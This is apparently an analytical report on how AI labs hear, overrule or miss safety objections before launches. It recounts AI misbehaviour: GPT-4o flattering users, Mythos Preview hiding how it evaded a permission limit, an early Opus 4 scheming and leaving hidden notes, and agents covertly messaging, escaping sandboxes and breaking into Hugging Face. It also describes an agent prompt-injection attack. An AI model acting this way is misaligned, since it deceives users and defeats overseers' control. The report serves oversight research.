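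SB 53 is more specific about staff concerns. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

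Large developers must also offer a way to report such concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on its investigation and response, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Of these rules, this one comes closest to recording dissent. But a tester who only thinks that a launch needs three more weeks of testing may not know of a danger serious enough to report, and the directors might not see a quarterly report until after the launch.

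Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to make specific people or bodies responsible for managing severe risks, supporting and monitoring that work, overseeing it, and independently checking that it is adequate. They also agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's signs of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving safety assessors enough independence, and asking staff in anonymous surveys whether they feel comfortable raising concerns.

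The survey is a good idea because it can show when people are staying silent, which a list of complaints would miss. Neither the California law nor the code gives safety staff a veto or requires an executive to answer an ordinary objection before a launch.

### What staff say about the practice

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is to judge these arrangements from outside. The company fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that until they were fired they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that OpenAI had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They feared their dismissal would make their former colleagues afraid to do the same.

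According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Tomek Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. The researchers believe they acted within the scope of their jobs, and according to the letter, the internal policies for that investigation were still being developed at the time.

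OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to judge who is right. The researchers' praise for the earlier culture is fairly good evidence of what it was like, since people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter the company. But the praise also helps their own case, because they argue that they followed the norms of the time. Their fear about their colleagues is a prediction by people who no longer work there.

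The disagreement about what the policies allowed is a problem for consultation whichever side is right. A tester who is unsure what they may show an outside expert will probably wait for permission, and the wait can take up the weeks in which a model is still easy to change. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had clarified its rules for escalating concerns. In November the company published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which sets out procedures for outside assessors working on its premises, including for their discussions with employees.

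## What happened when safety objections came late or were overruled?

Safety objections can fail because staff hear about a decision only after the company is committed to it, or because executives hear the objection in time and go ahead anyway. Sometimes nobody asks the people who would have objected.

It helps to compare real cases by who objected, whether the company was already committed, what the objectors knew that the decision-makers didn't, whether the decision changed, and what happened afterwards. Every case below involves OpenAI, partly because the company published a detailed account of one and former executives had to testify about others in a lawsuit. The cases therefore can't show that OpenAI treats objections worse than its competitors do.

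### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, and by the next day the update had reached all users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first short statement about the problem.

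On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an objection that the company heard before the launch and overruled.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Engineers shape each update partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

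The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

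Before the launch, OpenAI ran safety tests and automated tests of the model's abilities and personality. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test to see how they rated it and how much they used it.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly called it sycophantic, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

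OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users in the A/B test liked the model, and later concluded that "this was the wrong call".

The testers knew something the measurements had missed, but they couldn't say exactly what it was. Others at OpenAI might have been able to help them identify it. Researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and the engineers knew they had started rewarding answers users liked. OpenAI doesn't say whether these groups shared what they knew. If they didn't, this was probably a hidden profile, a situation in which a group can find the answer only by combining what each member knows.

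The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and it used such ratings as one of its measures in the test. A model that has learned to flatter people will do well on both, even if its answers are no better.

Whether the launch was a bad decision at the time depends partly on the testers' record, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the testers had said that all the earlier updates felt off too, and had been wrong every time, the company had some reason to discount their impressions. But it could still have waited a few days, asked them for examples of what bothered them, and written a test based on their answers. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not planned to announce it, so no customer was waiting for a promised date. A short delay would have done little harm, which makes the decision hard to defend even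 without hindsight.

OpenAI watched how people used the new model over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback couldn't undo the effects of any bad advice that people had already followed. OpenAI acknowledged that many people now asked ChatGPT about deeply personal matters, and that it had not paid enough attention to this.

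OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

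A tester who thinks a model feels wrong can now cite OpenAI's published commitment. But OpenAI didn't say who decides whether a vague impression is serious enough to stop a launch, or promise that this person would answer the tester in writing.

Asking the testers earlier would probably not have helped much, because each change looked good by itself and the sycophancy may have appeared only once the engineers combined them. The testers saw the finished model before the launch, when OpenAI could still have easily held it back, but OpenAI gave their feedback too little weight.

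### A launch party before the tests

When OpenAI first released GPT-4o, in May 2024, its safety staff complained that they had been given very little time to test it. The Washington Post reported this in July, in an investigation republished by the Sun Journal and based partly on interviews with three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, and later wrote its first rules for assessing catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was its first big opportunity to apply them. But the company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. Although employees complained, the testers squeezed their evaluations into a single week.

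These employees expected the model to pass. They objected because they thought OpenAI was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought, not because they had found a danger. They knew how much time the work needed, but nobody moved the launch date to allow for it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. The company had also held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. An anonymous member of the team responsible for the tests said a week was enough to complete them but the timing had been "squeezed".

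The same person said that in April he talked to company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and they agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team rehearsed for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the model was ready. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

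The fallback plan was a good idea. OpenAI had fixed the launch date but not which version of the model it would release, so a tester who found a serious fault the day before could still affect which version the company released. But the plan only protected people against faults that testers could find in a week, and it didn't give the advisers more time.

Outside experts had longer to test the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* describes testing of successive versions by more than 100 red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, from early March to late June 2024. They started about two months before the May launch and continued for more than a month after it. Their work after the launch could no longer influence what OpenAI released in May, but could help the company fix the model or decide when to add features.

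Most of the employees had expected no catastrophe after the launch, and none followed. That doesn't show that a week was enough, because inadequate checks are a risk even when nothing goes wrong.

Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The anonymous tester said the team had concluded "Let's not do it again", and Held said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

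Less than a year later, in April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's process told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate the newest models, compared with several months before. Some of those testing the o3 model had less than a week. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

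Automation could reasonably explain some of the difference in testing time. A computer can run thousands of prepared questions overnight, but someone has to think of the questions first. The testers who discovered new dangers in GPT-4 after two months would have missed them if they had stopped after a week. The Financial Times compared recent models mainly with GPT-4, so its report is better evidence that some testers had too little time than of exactly how fast testing times fell.

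### The test in India

A safety board cannot object to a release it does not know about. Microsoft, which invested heavily in OpenAI and uses its models, has described a Deployment Safety Board that the two companies ran jointly. In 2021 they set up its procedures for reviewing the most advanced models before their first release.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for the New Yorker. Bing users didn't know they were trying an unreleased model. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft at first denied the story but later confirmed the test.

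OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently didn't tell the board about the test in India, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Altman had also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

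It is hard to tell what the safety board would have said about India, but people there soon noticed problems with a Microsoft chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Microsoft announced its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, and people who had long conversations with it reported very similar behaviour.

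The complaint doesn't establish that the chatbot was running on GPT-4, but it suggests that anyone collecting reports from India could have had almost three months' warning. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned.

Microsoft says it and OpenAI used their joint review process for several models, including GPT-4. This is consistent with the reports about India if the review came after the test but before the wider release. Even so, a board meant to review a model before its first release can't do so once members of the public are using it.

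A similar dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Futurism, Murati testified in a video deposition, shown in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board.

Accounts differ on whether the board eventually reviewed the model. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released it without a review. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations whom Musk's side had hired, told the jury that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was answering a question that assumed the allegation was true, and he did not investigate whether it was.

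In both Murati's and Toner's accounts, someone had to rely on a spoken assurance about what a safety board or a lawyer had said. If approvals have to be in writing and everyone involved can read them, a colleague can check such an assurance in a minute.

### Adult content in ChatGPT

In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, a feature OpenAI planned to introduce that December. He stood by the decision when people criticised it, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

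Altman had posted the announcement without telling staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI missed the December date. In January 2026 it described its plans to a council of outside advisers it had chosen, and they unanimously opposed the feature. They thought minors would find ways to use it and that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One adviser feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach".

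OpenAI's own tests supported the worry about minors. The company planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of asking everyone for identification. The Decoder puts the error rate at 12%, while The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts it at about 10%, citing the Financial Times. At either rate, launching the feature with this system would have let in a large number of children.

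Engineers had also found it harder than expected to get the models to reliably produce sexual content, which OpenAI had trained them to avoid. When the engineers used training data that included such content, the models also described illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. Some employees asked what any of this had to do with OpenAI's mission to build AI that benefits humanity.

Some investors also objected, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". In March 2026 the company postponed the feature indefinitely and said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Earlier, it had told the Wall Street Journal, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar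 opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

The decision changed even though the objections came after a public announcement and a missed deadline, so announcing a date doesn't always commit a company to it. Withdrawing this feature was embarrassing, but few customers had built anything around it. Postponing GPT-4o in May 2024 would probably have been harder.

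The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI listens to safety advice. The advisers, engineers, staff and investors all objected within a few months, while families were suing the company over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI might have overruled the same advice from its advisers if it had expected the feature to make a lot of money.

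One senior opponent of the feature had left by the time OpenAI shelved it. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in Futurism that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who worked on safety, in early January. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI fired her, but colleagues who believe she lost her job for objecting may keep their own doubts to themselves, even if they are mistaken.

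Earlier consultation would have been most useful here. If Altman had asked the engineers and advisers in September 2025, they could have told him that nobody had yet shown the age checks or filters worked well enough. OpenAI might still have pursued the idea, but it could have done the research before promising a date. Instead, the company spent five months on a feature it then shelved, and had to abandon its plans in public.

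### Which failures can earlier consultation cure?

Maya, who wanted a dog, could have let her flatmates down in three ways. She could have asked about allergies only after bringing the dog home, asked beforehand and got the dog even though one flatmate was allergic, or asked only the flatmate who loves dogs. Asking earlier would have solved only the first problem.

OpenAI's testers were in a similar position at the launch of GPT-4o in 2024. They needed more time, and would have had it if the leaders had set the date after asking how long the tests would take. Testers can't test a finished model before it exists, but they can prepare their tools, estimate how long the work will take, and agree with executives on what to do if the results are bad. OpenAI's team did much of this in April, but had to fit it around a date that somebody else had chosen.

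Executives who reject an objection might have been slightly more open to it a month earlier, when they had less invested in the plan, but they might still have rejected it. The sycophancy update shows that even early feedback needs to carry some weight in the decision. A company can decide in advance which concerns will delay a release, and can require anyone who overrules a tester to explain why.

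Executives will sometimes be right to overrule their safety staff. A tester may be mistaken, or may overlook the benefits of a release, and a company that acts on every objection gives everyone a veto. A written explanation of why an objection was overruled lets people check later whether the executive considered it properly, though it doesn't prevent a bad decision.

Nemawashi depends on the sponsor being willing to approach everyone concerned, and a sponsor who expects a refusal has a reason to leave someone out. The joint safety board needed to know about every planned test, and OpenAI needed a way to withhold a model until the board approved its use. For example, the engineers who control access to a new model could refuse to connect it to any product without the board's written approval, so a sponsor who disagreed would have to persuade the board.

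### Quarrels leak, agreements don't

These cases show that safety objections sometimes come late, are overruled or are never made. They can't show how often this happens, because an engineer who loses the argument and resigns is more likely to talk to a journalist than one who reports a fault and sees it fixed.

Suppose safety staff at a lab raise 100 objections in a year. The executives accept 80 of them and reject 20. Journalists hear about 5% of the accepted objections and half of the rejected ones. The public then learns about

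- accepted objections: 0.05 × 80 = 4
- rejected objections: 0.5 × 20 = 10

The lab accepted four in five safety objections. But 10 of the 14 objections reported in the news, or 71%, were unsuccessful, so a careful reader might conclude that the lab usually ignores its safety staff.

The numbers are invented, but the size of the distortion follows a simple rule:

reported odds of rejection = true odds × (chance that a rejected objection leaks ÷ chance that an accepted one leaks)

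In this example, the lab rejects 20 objections for every 80 it accepts, so the true odds of rejection are 0.25. Rejected objections are ten times as likely to leak, so the odds among reported objections are 2.5, or 10 rejected for every 4 accepted. If rejected objections were only twice as likely to leak, the same news coverage would mean true odds of 1.25, and the lab would be rejecting about 56% of objections. Nobody knows how much more likely rejected objections are to leak at any AI company, so we can't determine which of these labs we are looking at, even from a complete collection of news reports.

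Some rejected objections never become public either. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements that prevented them from warning the public about risks. People may also stay quiet to protect their jobs. If enough objections stay private, news coverage could make a lab look better than it is.

Outcomes also affect which cases become public. If OpenAI had ignored its testers' doubts about an update and users had been happy with it, the company would have had no reason to publish an explanation. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent those in which the objectors were right. Someone who reads only about these cases may think that executives should never overrule a safety tester.

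Cases where nobody consulted the safety staff are probably the hardest to count. Unlike a tester who is overruled, a safety board that is never told about a test doesn't know there is anything to object to until someone outside the board notices. In India, the people who noticed didn't know which model they were using.

The evidence also varies in quality between cases. OpenAI itself described its mistake with the sycophancy update, and had little reason to invent an objection that made its decision look worse. The account of the 2024 launch relies mostly on anonymous sources, but an OpenAI representative confirmed the single week of testing and the fallback plan. Journalists reported the India test, and Microsoft eventually confirmed that it had happened. Reports about the adult feature come largely from unnamed people, although OpenAI's repeated delays were public.

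To find out how often labs ignore safety objections, a researcher would need a list of every objection that staff raised over some period, including those that led to a quiet fix, with the date of each objection and the date when executives became committed to the release. A lab that kept such records could let an outside auditor count the objections without publishing any details of its models. Until a lab does this, nobody can say whether the sycophancy update, which went out to 500 million people, was a rare lapse or an ordinary decision that happened to go wrong.

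## What happened when safety staff or outside testers were asked early?

AI companies have sometimes changed a model, or limited who could use it, because of tests done while the release decision was still open. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, but offered it only to selected organisations.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company set aside 24 hours, for the first time, to examine an early version's alignment before deploying it widely inside the company. Early results during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic was concerned enough to want some assurance that it wouldn't damage internal systems.

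According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card, staff couldn't use the model in tools that let it act on its own until about twelve assessments were finished. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran these in parallel and found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic made the model available internally on 24 February.

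Anthropic consulted its reviewers while they could still have kept the model off its systems, but they missed the most worrying behaviour. It emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. On rare occasions, early versions did things they clearly weren't allowed to do, and even more rarely they seemed to hide it. In one case the model hid how it had got around a restriction on its permissions. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank IST, adds that the reviewers had found it hard to test the long tasks across networks that worried Anthropic most.

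Rare behaviour is difficult to catch in a day. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000. If reviewers watch it do 1,000 tasks, the chance that they see this at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If staff then give it 100,000 tasks, it will happen about ten times on average. A short review can only rule out fairly common faults, and it can't show what a model does on the third day of a three-day task.

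OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience. Limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A small, monitored trial among employees can therefore be a useful second round of consultation, although it exposes the company's own systems to whatever the first round missed.

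Anthropic also discovered mistakes late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview. These mistakes could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and overestimate how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review process before internal deployment, so the company has kept some form of early review.

Anthropic decided to limit access because of other tests. It found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability is valuable to people who repair software, but it would also help criminals. Anthropic therefore gave the model to a few partners, including organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity.

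The test results influenced Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, although its written rules did not require it to act on them. The company concluded under its Responsible Scaling Policy that catastrophic risks remained low, so the policy would have allowed a release to everyone. According to a footnote in the system card, the policy was not the reason for withholding the model.

It is harder to know whether anyone had to give up a plan. In Anthropic's description of how it assessed the model's risks, specialists write up their findings, colleagues give feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides what the findings mean for the company's overall view of risk. This order is sensible because people see the facts before anyone announces a conclusion. But in its account of the release decision, the company doesn't say who proposed limiting access, whether anyone objected,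 or whether executives had already planned a general launch.

Commercial interest may have made the choice to restrict the model easier. Anthropic gave up sales, but it gained publicity and closer relations with important software companies, and it avoided the risk that a customer would use its newest product in a major cyberattack. It also planned to use what it learned to develop safeguards for future models that it could sell more widely. But commercial interest alone doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted this model and not its earlier ones. The test results explain that difference, so early testing probably influenced the decision most. The 24-hour review had much less influence, because its reviewers approved the model before the hacking results came in.

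### Two groups of outside testers in 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive people. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future versions of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

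Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. Its own staff had noticed similar tendencies. Anthropic explained that the early version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, and said it had since corrected this. After more training and further tests of its own, Anthropic judged the problem much smaller in the finished model and released it.

Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had advised against releasing. But Anthropic would have continued training the model anyway, and its staff already knew about part of the problem. Apollo probably made the problem clearer and harder to ignore, but it seems Anthropic would not have released the faulty version even without Apollo's advice.

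The case also shows a drawback of asking early. Apollo tested an early version of the model that Anthropic could still change, so its results didn't describe the version that customers received. Outsiders need to test both an early version, while the company can still fix problems, and the final version, to see whether the fixes worked.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, could operate a web browser and a virtual computer for a user. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped test it. OpenAI described their work that September.

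The British testers began in May, before the launch, and tried to get around the safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI gave them things an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, including unpublished details of the safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. Over several months they sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on this product and on GPT-5, a model it released in August. OpenAI fixed faults, retrained some of its filters and let the testers try again.

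The American testers found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were harmless because of other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

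This is a good example of why a company should consult people with different expertise. A specialist who knew only conventional security might have agreed with OpenAI's engineers, and a specialist in hijacking agents might have missed the flaws. But the American team used its early access mainly to learn how the product worked, then tested the released version. Its findings made the product safer, but they are weak evidence that early consultation changed the launch.

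In both parts of this work, OpenAI probably made the repairs because of what the testers found, not because of an incident. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make them, since customers don't want an agent that strangers can hijack, and the flaws the American testers found took only a day to fix. A request to delay the product by three months would have been a harder test of how seriously OpenAI took the testers' advice.

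### What OpenAI's staff knew before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that different people at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem up to seven weeks earlier.

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could download software packages only through a shared internal server. During training in May, some of them found they could also leave files there for other agents to read, and agents began using the server as a message board. Agents then exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and shared the method.

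| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what this meant |
| 27 June | Staff on call | Agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board and a route into the network | They advised that the test didn't need to stop |
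| 5 July | Incident responders | Somebody had gained administrator-level control of the server | OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Security staff | The server's login credentials were being used suspiciously | OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The rebuild happened to erase the message board. By 8 July the agents had built another one and reached the internet again. Many of them were stuck on tasks in a hacking test called ExploitGym and looked for the answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

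*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, which found that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. According to OpenAI's timeline, the staff on call had understood a good deal of it by 27 June, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

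This resembles a hidden profile. The team in May had seen forbidden internet access, the staff on call in June knew that agents were using the server to communicate, and the responders in July knew that someone had taken it over. Anyone who knew all three facts would have had a strong reason to keep the tests off. Before restarting them, a leader could have asked each team that worked with the server what it had seen recently. These conversations might have prevented the break-in, but only if someone also recognised that the agents were likely to try again.

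OpenAI was also using automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert doesn't help if the person who receives it decides nothing needs to stop, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI has since begun clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

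OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their assignment covered only 7 to 13 July. They wrote 91 pages on the agents' behaviour that week, but the assignment excluded the weeks when staff saw the warnings and did not pass them on.

OpenAI's disclosure also helped a competitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have understood these incidents before the search, so asking staff for objections earlier probably wouldn't have revealed them.

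### OpenAI's two slowdowns

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

The August slowdown was caused by the Hugging Face incident and by test results for Astra, which was still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI explained that it had concluded the night before, based on the previous few days' tests and experts' assessments, that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's rules already committed it to pausing a model at that level until it had better safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of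 Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay the release.

The Astra decision is a much better example of early consultation than the incident. Staff tested the model during development, and a rule written well before the launch specified what a bad result would mean. Because of the rule, the testers only had to show that the model might have critical hacking abilities, without having to persuade an executive that such abilities were a reason to stop.

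The Hugging Face break-in probably made OpenAI's slowdown wider than the Astra results alone would have. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, names both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for urgency. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model that had taken part in the break-in. A worrying result for Astra would not by itself have required such broad changes.

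OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and the company also accepted delays to its research. It therefore had commercial reasons not to slow down, at least in the short term. But another break-in could eventually drive away customers or lead to stricter laws, so its motives may not have been purely about safety.

The second slowdown began with another escape. On 20 September a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training, testing and most other use of its most capable models until 1 October.

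OpenAI explained, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Writing this assumption down was useful because nobody could reasonably argue that the safety case still held once the model had reached the internet. Staff didn't need to prove that the chatbot visit had caused any harm.

OpenAI also reacted faster than it had in June, when the staff on call let a test continue after finding a message board and a route into the network. In September, it paused its top models over a visit to a chatbot. Its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for ruling out a false alarm after the most severe alerts.

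The September pause clearly followed an incident, and early consultation didn't start it. But the rules that made OpenAI respond more firmly came largely from its mistakes in the summer. Hugging Face, which had no say in the tests, bore some of the harm from those mistakes.

### Evaluators with employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but thought the details still needed work.

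If companies keep these promises, outsiders could raise objections while a model is still in training. Before September they had some access, but a company usually chose what they saw and when. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A review like this can improve a company's argument that a model is safe, but it has less influence over a model that people are already using.

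METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report under the older terms, in an October paper titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers began before Anthropic announced the new arrangements, didn't have the promised access, and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

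The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in making the models behave well. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

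The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider therefore needs to see the unfavourable examples as well as the company's summary, just as an approver needs to hear an objection in the objector's own words.

Monitoring also limits what staff can object to. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, calculate from Anthropic's figures that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and that people read about 50 of them. People see roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer. The report also finds that humans still make the important decisions about whether to go ahead, but increasingly depend on AI systems to choose and summarise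 the evidence.

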